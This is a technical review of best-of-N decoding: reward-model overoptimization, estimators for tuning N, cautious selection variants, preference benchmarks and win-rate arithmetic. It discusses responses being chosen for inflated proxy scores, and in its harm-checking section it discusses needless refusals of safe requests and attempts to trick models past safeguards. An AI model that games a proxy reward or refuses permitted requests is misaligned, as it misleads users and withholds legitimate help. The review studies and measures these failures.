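Khalaf and colleagues also give a theorem that, under conditions they say best-of-N meets, the average true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

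They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which seems too strong. Suppose people like notes that score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99th, and dislike all the others. The probability that best-of-N returns a note that people like is then

0.9ᴺ − 0.5ᴺ + 1 − 0.99ᴺ

This rises from 41% at N = 1 to 63% at N = 3, drops to 29% at N = 25, and climbs to 92% at N = 256. The example is contrived, but it shows that one observed peak doesn't prove that larger values of N are worse, so researchers have to test them.

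*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in 2023, set the pattern for later gold-model experiments. Gao and colleagues trained proxies on the preferences of a fixed gold model and saw the gold score rise and then fall, a result that later papers treat as typical. Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar experiment, using a language model with 1.4 billion parameters to generate 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Their gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. The proxies had only 44 million parameters and learned from between 10,000 and 80,000 labelled pairs. Because a gold model's labels are consistent, unlike those of human raters, the researchers also trained proxies with 25% label noise.

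With some of these proxies, the gold score peaked and then fell as N increased. When a proxy conflicted with the gold model throughout, the best choice was the unchanged reference model. We can't infer from such small proxies where the peak would be for a current reward model, but they do show that a peak can occur when the proxy's only fault is that it learned its target imperfectly.

Another of their experiments shows that small errors in the score can hurt best-of-N. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the score equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. As N increased, the true reward from best-of-N rose and then fell. They compared it with soft best-of-N, which draws one of the N candidates at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × reward). A lower λ means weaker selection. Even when the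 score was wrong for only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached roughly 50.

### Correct answers on GSM8K

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, provide newer evidence from GSM8K. They stored 512 responses from each of three small language models to each of the 1,319 test problems, and used two reward models as scorers. With the scorer called OASST, the average score of the selected response rose with N, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The change in accuracy from one sample to best-of-256, in percentage points, depended heavily on the scorer:

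| Language model | OASST scorer (1.4 billion parameters) | Skywork scorer (1.7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +4.23 | +23.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.51 | +15.92 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | −1.50 | +3.11 |

With the OASST scorer, Gemma had passed its peak by N = 256 but was still well ahead of a single sample. Qwen did best at N = 1, so additional samples either didn't help or made its results worse. With the Skywork scorer, all three models gained from best-of-256. The two scorers are about the same size, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the difference.

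These results measure correctness, not preference. A response counts as right if its final number matches the answer, however badly it explains the steps. A reader who doesn't check the arithmetic may prefer a clear wrong solution to a terse right one, so accuracy could fall while preference rises. The experiment still shows that a reward score can keep rising while accuracy, which matters to the user, falls.

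An example in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) suggests how this happens. In one GSM8K problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond. The question asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. The response that OASST ranked first out of 1,000 works through numbered steps, but takes half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's and arrives at 50. For another problem, a short, correct solution ranked 976th out of 1,000. Yu and colleagues conclude that reward models can score responses highly for length rather than quality, and that a larger N gives best-of-N more elaborate responses to choose from.

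### Estimating every N from one pool

Finding the peak requires measuring the target at many values of N. Running best-of-N separately for each value would be wasteful, because one pool of responses contains many possible best-of-N draws. For example, a pool of four notes contains six pairs, each a valid set of candidates for best-of-2. The subset-averaging estimator finds the winner of every subset of size N and averages the winners' target scores.

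Nobody has to list the subsets. Rank the M responses in the pool from the lowest reward to the highest. The response at rank r wins a subset only if the other N − 1 members all come from the r − 1 responses below it. Its share of the wins is

weight = C(r − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With M = 4 and N = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

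Now give each note a target score, such as the share of raters who prefer it to a fixed baseline note:

| Rank by reward | Target score | Weight at N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.3 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.6 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Estimate** | | **0.55** | **0.65** | **0.65** | **0.60** |

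The reward model ranks the most-liked note second, so in this pool best-of-4 never selects it and best-of-2 sometimes does. As the number of candidates increases, the preference estimate rises from 0.55 to 0.65 and then falls to 0.60, while the reward score can only rise.

The estimator is unbiased, so over many pools it averages to the true best-of-N value, whatever the pool size. But it gets noisier as N approaches M. At N = 4, the estimate for this prompt depends on a single note. In a pool of 512 with N = 256, the top two responses carry three-quarters of the weight. The estimates for different values of N also come from the same responses, so a lucky pool can distort several neighbouring points on the curve.

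Its main drawback is that every response in the pool needs a target score. Scoring is easy when a program checks the final number, but human raters would have to read 675,328 responses to score the pool for one language model in the GSM8K experiment.

### Choosing N from a few human ratings

The method that Schweisthal and colleagues propose needs feedback on only one response per prompt. A company might have this already if its users rate the replies they receive. The rest of the pool needs reward scores, which cost little, and predicted target scores, which can come from any model that tries to guess the rating. For each prompt, the calculation has three steps:

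1. Apply subset averaging to the predicted target scores.
2. Take the one response that has a real rating and subtract its predicted score from that rating. Multiply the difference by a ratio that says how many times more likely best-of-N is to return this response than a single sample is.
3. Add the results of steps 1 and 2.

The estimate is the average over all prompts. If no two responses tie, the ratio is N × C(L, N − 1) / C(K, N − 1), where K is the number of other responses in the pool and L is the number of those with a lower reward score. So the method can be used without knowing the probability of a response, which is often unavailable through commercial interfaces.

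Take the same four notes with N = 2 and some imperfect predictions:

| Rank by reward | Real target score | Predicted score | Ratio | Correction if this note has the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4/3 | +0.13 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2 | −0.60 |

The predictions alone give an estimate of 0.77, which is too high because the predictor overrates the top note. The corrected estimate is 0.77, 0.77, 0.90 or 0.17, depending on which note happened to be rated. Each is a poor guess, but their average is 0.65, the same as subset averaging gave with all four real scores, so the errors cancel over many prompts.

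Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust because it combines a predictor with a ratio and can still be accurate if one of them is wrong. Here the ratio is right on average by construction, so a bad predictor makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. In the GSM8K tests with N = 4 or more, 95% confidence intervals built from predictions alone never contained the true accuracy.

Estimates for large N are still very noisy. A randomly chosen response is rarely one that best-of-256 would return, so most of the ratings provide almost no information about best-of-256. At N = 256, the 3,973 prompts provided only about as much information as 25 prompts would with direct evidence. Picking the N with the highest estimate is therefore risky because the noisiest estimates are the most likely to be far too high, which is the winner's curse again.

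Schweisthal and colleagues therefore add a safe rule. For each N above 1, it estimates the improvement over a single sample and calculates a lower confidence bound, which is widened because the rule compares several values of N. It picks the N with the highest lower bound, or N = 1 if no lower bound is above zero. With enough prompts, the chosen N should be no worse than a single sample in about 95% of cases.

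They tested the safe rule on the hardest pairing, Qwen with OASST, where any N above 1 does harm. In 100 repetitions, picking the highest doubly robust estimate lost 0.82 percentage points of accuracy on average and did harm 73% of the time. The safe rule did much better, losing 0.19 points on average and doing harm 14% of the time, but that rate is still well above the intended 5%. The confidence intervals were too narrow at large N. At N = 256, the nominal 95% intervals for this pairing contained the true value only 85% of the time.

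When the scorer is good, the rule also gains less than always using best-of-256. For Gemma with the Skywork scorer, it gained 20.57 points, compared with 23.71. All these tests used correct answers as the target. The same mathematics would apply equally well to human ratings, but the experiments don't show how many ratings it would take.

### Is well-tuned best-of-N already optimal?

If best-of-N gets worse past some N, another way of using the same samples might do better. Theoretical results on this appear to conflict. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can be suboptimal even with the best choice of N. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-N is optimal when N is well chosen.

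Huang and colleagues measure success by the average true reward. Their loss is the gap between a method's average true reward and that of some better model that serves as the standard. Two quantities determine how small the loss can be. The first, ε², is the reward model's average squared error on ordinary responses from the reference model. The other, C, measures how rarely the reference model writes the responses that the better model would give. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the results are:

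smallest loss that any method can guarantee: (C × ε²)^(1/2)

smallest loss that best-of-N can guarantee: (C × ε²)^(1/3)

If C × ε² is 0.001, these come to about 0.03 and 0.10. The difference arises because a larger N makes the pool more likely to contain an excellent response, but also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. The average error can be small even if the error on one response in 1,000 is huge. Best-of-10 has a 1% chance of drawing such a response, and best-of-1,000 has a 63% chance.

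Sriraman and Block instead measure success by the win rate against the reference model, and the reward model's error by how often it puts two ordinary responses in the wrong order. A pair counts as half an error when either the reward model or the true reward, but not both, scores the two responses equally. They argue that both measures are closer to practice, since reward models learn from comparisons and nobody observes a true numerical reward. Multiplying every score by ten also changes the squared error without changing which response best-of-N returns.

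How many samples (N) to draw depends on whether the goal is a high average reward or a high win rate. Suppose 999 notes in 1,000 have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the remaining note is a masterpiece worth 10. With a perfect scorer, best-of-19 wins 95% of comparisons with a single sample and has an average reward of 1.1. Best-of-1,000 wins 99.9% and has an average reward of 6.7. Someone who cares about average reward therefore has reason to use a large N, since the extra samples raise it sixfold, but a real scorer's worst errors also turn up at that size. The win rate rises by only five points, so a small N gets most of that benefit while rarely meeting those errors.

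So the two results don't contradict each other, as Sriraman and Block acknowledge. Both papers, which share Adam Block as an author, say that N needs tuning and that too large an N leads to over-optimisation. Huang and colleagues also found that best-of-N is close to optimal when every response is either right or wrong, as in all their main experiments. For graded rewards, the papers disagree about whether average reward is meaningful. Sriraman and Block think it often isn't, and they show that a reward model can order pairs well and still lead to a large loss in average reward.

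Win rate is the natural measure for a claim that people prefer one response to another, and best-of-N with a tuned N is the main baseline to beat. The optimality result covers methods that draw complete responses from the reference model and then score them, but not methods that steer an unfinished response, which could in principle do better. Tuning N requires some data on the target preference, which best-of-N doesn't otherwise use.

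### Pessimistic and cautious selection

Several variants try to make a large N safe. One, Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism, limits how strongly selection can favour high scores. It gives each candidate a weight of max(0, (reward − λ) / β), where the user chooses β and the method sets λ so that the weights average 1. It then accepts or rejects candidates at random so that each one's chance of being returned is roughly proportional to its weight.

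If four notes score 1, 2, 3 and 4, then β = 1 gives λ = 1.67 and target probabilities of 0, 0.08, 0.33 and 0.58. At β = 0.25, the top note gets all the probability, as in best-of-N. At β = 2, the probabilities are 0.06, 0.19, 0.31 and 0.44. Because β, rather than N, now controls how strongly the method favors high scores, a larger pool can't lower its guaranteed performance.

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with the pessimistic method, using pools of 8,192 responses from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. On GSM8K with the OASST scorer, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.61% relative to the unaided model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.87%. With a stronger scorer, ArmoRM, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.12% and the pessimistic method by 12.44%, a difference within the margin of error. But this comparison used the best β for the pessimistic method and a fixed, very large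 N for best-of-N. Sriraman and Block say that when N was also tuned in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N mostly achieved better results or needed fewer samples. Yu and colleagues interpret the results similarly.

Sriraman and Block propose a different penalty on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. They prove that their method keeps the optimal win rate and doesn't deteriorate as N grows, and that the pessimistic method's win rate can be arbitrarily worse than theirs.

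The cautious method of Yu and colleagues corrects individual scores. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. When the network meets an unusual response, it reproduces the representation badly, and the size of its mistake serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The method then returns the candidate with the highest value of

reward − λ × unfamiliarity

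If λ is 0.8, a note with a reward of 2.0 and an unfamiliarity of 1.5 gets a final score of 0.8. A note with a reward of 1.4 and an unfamiliarity of 0.3 gets 1.16, so it ranks higher.

Yu and colleagues tested it with Llama 3.2 3B and the OASST scorer on GSM8K, on harder mathematics problems from MATH-500, and on mixed reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They trained the small network only on GSM8K problems. Each cell gives accuracy at the best N, followed by accuracy at N = 512:

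| Test | Best-of-N | Cautious method | Unfamiliarity alone, ignoring the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the cautious method beat best-of-N with its best-performing N by 3.3 points, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. This is better evidence than a win over best-of-512 would be, although the cautious method had an additional setting to tune. On the other two tests, it led well-tuned best-of-N by about one point, and the intervals overlap.

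On all three tests, choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward score beat best-of-N at its best N. On BIG-Bench Hard it also beat the cautious method by more than four points, so including the reward score made the choice worse. OASST's scores may simply be inaccurate on those tasks. Yu and colleagues' examples suggest that choosing by familiarity worked partly because it favoured responses in the required format, which helps when a program has to find the final answer. But people choosing between two notes to a neighbour might prefer the less typical one, and a penalty on unfamiliar text would lower its score.

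## Which prompts and preference data can test the claim?

A prompt set is a list of requests. Each method under test answers all of them, and an evaluator compares the new responses. A set of labelled pairs records past comparisons, each with a prompt, two existing responses, and a rater's choice between them. Researchers use both, but only a prompt set can test whether people prefer a search method's responses.

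Existing preference data can't show whether people would like a search method's new responses, because nobody has rated them. Suppose a dataset records that a rater preferred note A about the barking dog to note B, and a search method then writes note C. A reward model trained on the dataset can score C, but that score is a prediction from the same sort of model that guided the search. The pairs are useful for training a reward model, or for testing one by counting how often it gives the preferred response the higher score.

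If a dataset holds several rated responses to each prompt, a researcher can test reranking on those responses by having a reward model pick one and looking up its rating. This can't test a method that writes new text, and the stored responses usually come from models other than the reference model.

### The main prompt sets

| Prompt set | Contents | Usual evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions, mostly general chat | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
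| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 prompts, mostly technical | Win rate against a March 2023 version of GPT-4 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts | Win rate against a newer baseline, o3-mini for the hard prompts |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn dialogues in eight categories | A score from 1 to 10 for each response |
| WildBench | 1,024 tasks from real conversations with ChatGPT | Scores and pairwise comparisons, with a checklist for each task |

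In all five, a judge model normally does the evaluating, though human raters could read the same responses.

AlpacaEval's instructions are meant to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). Researchers usually report its win rate adjusted for length. Its developers warn in the documentation that the instructions may not represent advanced use and that the benchmark doesn't measure risks (Tatsu Lab, *AlpacaEval*). It also has few prompts about coding, medicine, finance, law or mathematics (Raju, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*). Both AlpacaEval and the first Arena-Hard are entirely in English.

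Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, sorted 200,000 of these prompts into 4,000 topics. They had GPT-4 Turbo count how many of seven qualities, such as specificity, domain knowledge and complexity, each prompt had. They dropped prompts with fewer than six of the qualities and topics that averaged below five, then took two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored well, while one labelled "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored badly. A request for a note to a neighbour would probably have failed the filter too, so a win on Arena-Hard v0.1 is weak evidence about everyday writing.

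The creative-writing prompts in version 2 fill some of that gap. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the version's 750 prompts are split 500 to 250, but *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes them as evenly split, which seems to be a mistake. The official collection, LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, lists the dataset's last update as May 2025. The dataset card for version 0.1, Hugging Face's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, gives its licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use.

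A benchmark's instructions to the judge also define which preference it measures. Under Arena-Hard's default instructions, which appear in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the judge first writes its own answer, then compares both responses with it, looks for mistakes, and considers whether each response is helpful, relevant and concise. If the prompt is ambiguous, the judge should favour a response that asks the user for more information over one that guesses. A reply asking when the dog barks could therefore beat a note with a guessed time, even if most users just wanted the note.

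In its second turn, MT-Bench asks a follow-up question ("now make it shorter") after each method's own first response, so two methods no longer answer the same prompt. A researcher can give both methods the same first response or have the evaluator compare whole dialogues, but should report which.

People also change these benchmarks but keep the names. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) uses a version of GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 Turbo as the AlpacaEval 2 baseline, and GPT-4o as the judge on all three of its benchmarks. Its win rates are therefore not directly comparable with those on the official leaderboard.

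### Saturation, and what to do about it

Strong models now usually beat the older baselines. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 86.8 on the hard prompts in Arena-Hard v2 and 92.4 on the creative ones. On version 0.1, OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 0.79 out of 1, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page.

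A baseline that weak, like a single sample, makes it hard to tell strong methods apart. If best-of-N beats the old baseline 90% of the time and search beats best-of-N 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that search beats the old baseline 91.7% of the time, only 1.7 points more than best-of-N does.

The remedy is again to compare search directly with best-of-N on the same prompts. This doesn't help if the prompts are so easy that every response is good, but most search experiments use small open models, for which the prompts are still hard enough to show differences. *JudgeArena* (2026) reports that on AlpacaEval and both versions of Arena-Hard, scores rose with model size from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. MT-Bench didn't separate the models this clearly. Arena-Hard v2 was the hardest English benchmark for every model in the study's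 comparison of open models.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures saturation by dividing the range of scores among the top models by a measure of the uncertainty in those scores. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, had a range of 3.9 points and a ratio of 0.51, while a benchmark with a range of 11.4 points had a ratio of 1.23. The same calculation would work for decoding methods instead of models.

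### Separating models and separating decoders

Li and colleagues define separability as the percentage of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. To get the intervals, they resample a benchmark's judgments 100 times and see how much each model's score moves. Their comparison first appeared in LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), a blog post by the group behind Chatbot Arena. It covered 20 models, which make 190 pairs:

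| Benchmark | Separability | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 87.4% | 166 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 83.2% | 158 |
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 43 |

These percentages depend on the models compared, which date from early 2024, as well as on the benchmarks. When Raju and colleagues repeated the exercise a few months later with ten models, Arena-Hard separated 80% of the 45 pairs and AlpacaEval 73.3%. The choice of prompts also affects how many pairs a benchmark separates. When Li and colleagues applied their filter to WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the selected prompts separated 86.7% of model pairs, compared with 75.6% for 250 prompts chosen at random.

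A benchmark that separates models well may still fail to separate two decoders of one model. The 20 models included GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose late-2023 versions have length-controlled win rates of 50.0% and 19.3% in the AlpacaEval results of Dubois and colleagues. Almost any benchmark would detect a gap that large. Two decoders of one model share its knowledge and many of its mistakes, so their scores might differ by two or three points. On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, GPT-4.1 scored 60.6, with an interval from 58.0 to 62.4. If a better decoder raised that score by two points, the two intervals would overlap and the pair would count as inseparable.

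Li and colleagues mention this difficulty for near-equal models, such as two checkpoints from one training run. *SimGuide* (2026) provides some direct evidence for methods that share a model, although its task is planning for users with known preferences. It makes five comparisons between ways of representing a user's preferences. All five differences were statistically clear with Llama 3.3 70B, three with the stronger GPT-4o, and only two with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because several of the methods already got the maximum score on most tasks.

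The prompts are worth testing before the search method. One way is to compare best-of-16 with a single sample, using a scorer known to be good. If evaluators can't tell those apart on the chosen prompts, a tie between search and best-of-16 on the same prompts is little evidence that the two methods are equally good.

### What the labelled pairs contain

The ARGS reward model was trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022. The dataset is old enough that its responses contain mistakes a current model rarely makes, so it gives a reward model few examples of choosing between two good responses.

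UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from different models, and GPT-4 rated the responses. A reward model trained on these ratings learns to predict GPT-4's ratings. If a GPT model then judges the search results, the experiment could use no human preferences at all.

Nvidia's HelpSteer series uses human annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs of responses, with separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so researchers can check whether a scorer favours longer responses even when they are no better. HelpSteer3, from 2025, adds more than 40,000 preferences. Both have a CC BY 4.0 licence, which permits commercial use with attribution.

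PRISM is the dataset to use for questions about whose preferences are being measured. It records conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models, and links each rating to information about the person who gave it. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* announced a release of 140,000 more recent conversations, collected between April and July 2025 on the site formerly called Chatbot Arena.

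All of these are better suited to building a scorer than to judging a search method, and they can overstate how accurate the scorer will be in best-of-N. The two responses in a pair often come from different models, so a reward model can do well by recognising the stronger model's style. In best-of-N every candidate comes from the same model, so that shortcut is unavailable. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models are affected by which model wrote a response, using 977 prompts and responses from eight models. It found that they slightly favour text from the language model they were built on.

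### Choosing a scorer with RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model scores four responses, only one of which is right, so random guessing gets 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users. Malik and colleagues planned to release the data under the ODC-By licence.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must recognise |
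|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | The response that answers the question asked |
| Factuality | 475 | The response without factual errors |
| Safety | 450 | Correct refusal or compliance |
| Mathematics | 183 | The right answer |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | The response that obeys a rule such as "answer without the letter u" |
| Ties | 102 | Many equally good answers |

Ties contains prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, without strongly preferring red to green. A search method needs a scorer with this property, because if the scorer arbitrarily prefers some correct answers, the search will use its compute budget to look for them.

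The evidence that RewardBench 2 helps with choosing a scorer comes from a best-of-16 experiment. Malik and colleagues took prompts from seven other benchmarks and generated 16 responses to each with the TÜLU 3 8B model from before preference training. They used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring responses, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the resulting performance and the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. Six of the seven benchmarks check correctness or instruction following, and only AlpacaEval 2 measures preference. The researchers deliberately chose accuracy to avoid prescribing subjective tastes. The correlation is therefore good evidence that a high-scoring reward model will pick correct responses, but much weaker evidence that it will pick the ones people like.

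The correlation also depends on including some very bad reward models. Malik and colleagues publish both scores for 17 reward models they trained, some deliberately on reversed labels. The correlation is 0.92 across all 17 but falls to 0.66 without the three worst. One reward model scored 66.7 on the benchmark and averaged 50.0 in best-of-16, while another scored only 60.0 but averaged 53.6. The benchmark can rule out a poor reward model, but to choose between two decent ones, it's safer to try both with the actual reference model.

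Predicting how well a reward model will perform in best-of-N is harder when preferences are personal. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how reward models rank on personalised tests with how they rank when used in best-of-N. The rank correlation was 0.09 for tests built from Chatbot Arena and from PRISM, and 0.26 for the paper's own test. All the rank correlations it reports are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if it compared six reward models. With only six, chance could easily account for values this small.

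### Keeping training, tuning and test prompts apart

If the reward model was trained on raters' judgements of responses to the test prompts, it will choose better responses to those prompts than to new ones. This inflates any win for search over greedy decoding. It distorts a win over best-of-N less, because both methods use the same reward model, but it could still favour whichever method relies more on the scores.

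Overlap is easy to create by accident because the public datasets reuse each other's prompts. AlpacaEval took its 805 instructions from five older datasets, including 129 from the helpfulness test set of HH-RLHF. Those 129 aren't training prompts, but they come from the same collection, so they're an easy test for a scorer trained on HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback includes prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, so TruthfulQA isn't a fair check on a scorer trained on all of UltraFeedback. WildChat supplied prompts for WildBench, for most of RewardBench 2, and for NoveltyBench, a set of 1,100 prompts that call for varied responses.

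Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with twenty widely used benchmarks and made sure none overlapped. Researchers running a search experiment can check their prompts against the reward model's training data in the same way, looking first for identical prompts, then for long shared passages and close paraphrases. If the training data is secret, the only real protection is to write or collect new prompts.

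The tuning prompts must also be separate from the test prompts. Suppose a search method is exactly as good as best-of-N, so its true win rate is 50%. On 805 prompts, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 1.8 points. Someone who tries 20 settings on those prompts and reports the best should expect a win rate of about 53.3% if the results vary independently, or somewhat less in practice because the settings share prompts. On fresh prompts, the winning setting's expected win rate would be 50%.

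Arena-Hard v0.1 has two prompts per topic, so it can be split by topic, with 125 topics for tuning and 125 for testing. This prevents a setting from doing well on the test just because it was tuned on the same topics, but it halves the number of test prompts. If the laboratory running the test has already used a public benchmark for a year of development, that benchmark is also, in effect, a tuning set.

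### Prompts with nothing to choose between

Search can only help where the reference model's responses differ in quality. Malik and colleagues tried stronger generators, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, in their best-of-16 experiment. So many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made too little difference, and they went back to a weaker model.

If evaluators see no difference on 40% of the prompts, and the search method wins 60% of the comparisons on the rest, its overall win rate is 56%. A different mix of prompts would give the same method a different win rate. A researcher can measure the mix by drawing two ordinary samples per prompt and recording how often evaluators see a real difference in quality. Different wording alone doesn't count, since two polite notes about a dog can share hardly a sentence and still be equally good.

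Researchers can drop the flat prompts if they identify them using only ordinary samples from the reference model, before anyone runs the search. The claim then covers only prompts where responses vary. Dropping prompts after seeing which ones the search lost would make the test worthless. Anyone who plans to offer search to users should also report the result on the full mixture, since users will also send flat prompts, and search uses extra computation on those too.

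### Whose preferences?

Raters also differ in what they like. Suppose half of them like warm notes and choose the searched response 80% of the time, while the other half like brief notes and choose it 30% of the time. The win rate is 55%. If 80% of the panel liked warm notes, it would be 70%. A reader couldn't tell from either number that the method makes responses worse for raters who like brief notes.

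The raters should therefore resemble the people the claim is about, and the report should break down the results by rater as well as by prompt. Using several raters for each comparison helps distinguish real disagreement from carelessness. It also helps if they aren't from the same group as the raters whose preferences trained the reward model, since it has already learned that group's tastes.

### Checking for harm elsewhere

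People can prefer a method's responses even if it makes the model worse in ways that pairwise comparisons don't detect. Suppose the reference model complies with a certain dangerous request 2% of the time. A pool of 16 samples then contains at least one dangerous response 28% of the time, and a reward model that gives high scores to detailed, helpful text may well rank that response above 15 short refusals. Conversely, a reward model that gives high scores to harmlessness can rank one needless refusal above 15 reasonable answers.

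The search method and its baselines should therefore also answer prompts chosen to expose these failures, with the settings that won the preference test:

| Possible harm | Prompts | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | HarmfulQA, BeaverTails | Harmful responses, with and without attempts to trick the model |
| Needless refusals | XSTest, which includes safe requests that look dangerous | Refusals of safe requests |
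| Factual errors | TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions | False statements |
| Lost accuracy | GSM8K and similar tests | Wrong final answers |

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for comparing alignment methods that includes most of these tests. It measures safety by how often a model complies with plainly unsafe requests, and robustness by how often it does so when the user tries to get round its safeguards. Both matter for search, because a trick that works on one sample in 50 has more chances to work when there is a pool of samples.

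GSM8K belongs on the list because best-of-N can lower accuracy, as it did with the OASST scorer.

Using another model to count harmful responses and refusals can give badly wrong counts. Azmat and colleagues tested several models as detectors. One of the best, IBM's Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, labelled 79.4% of BeaverTails responses correctly, but its recall was only 22.1% on a set of refusals to XSTest prompts, which they attributed to trouble with subtle refusals. If two decoders' refusal rates differ by only a point or two, errors like these could easily hide the difference or produce a false one, so people should read at least a sample of the responses themselves.

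## How is a win rate computed, and how large must it be to count?

For each prompt, the evaluator prefers the searched response, prefers the baseline's response, or sees no difference. Score these outcomes as 1, 0 and ½. The win rate is the average score over all n prompts:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / n

Ten prompts might turn out like this:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
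|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome for search | win | loss | win | tie | win | loss | win | tie | loss | win |
| Score | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 |

If a method wins on five of ten prompts and ties on two, counting each tie as half a win gives it a win rate of (5 + 1)/10, or 60%. Under this rule, a method compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two methods turns 60% into 40%. Dropping the ties gives 5/8, or 62.5%, the win rate on the prompts where the evaluator saw a difference.

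Some judges give a probability instead of a verdict. AlpacaEval's judge gives the probability that it prefers the tested method's response, and the benchmark averages these probabilities. If the judge gave 0.7 on every prompt, the win rate would be 70%, but counting each prompt as a win would make it 100%. A report should therefore state whether it averaged probabilities or verdicts.

### Direct comparison or a fixed opponent

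There are two ways to compare search with best-of-N. The evaluator can compare their responses directly, or it can compare each method with a fixed opponent, such as GPT-4 Turbo, and the researcher then compares the two win rates. The two designs can give opposite answers. Suppose an evaluator ranks all three responses to each of ten prompts:

| Prompts | Ranking, best first | Search against opponent | Best-of-N against opponent | Search against best-of-N |
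|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | search, opponent, best-of-N | win | loss | win |
| 5 | best-of-N, search, opponent | win | win | loss |
| 3 | opponent, best-of-N, search | loss | loss | loss |
| **Search or best-of-N win rate** | | **70%** | **50%** | **20%** |

Search's win rate against the fixed opponent is 20 points higher than best-of-N's, but search loses to best-of-N on eight of ten prompts when the two are compared directly. The results differ even though the evaluator's rankings are consistent on every prompt. On those eight prompts, both methods beat the fixed opponent or both lose to it, so their win rates against it don't reflect that best-of-N was better. Only the direct comparison tests the claim that people prefer searched responses to best-of-N's.

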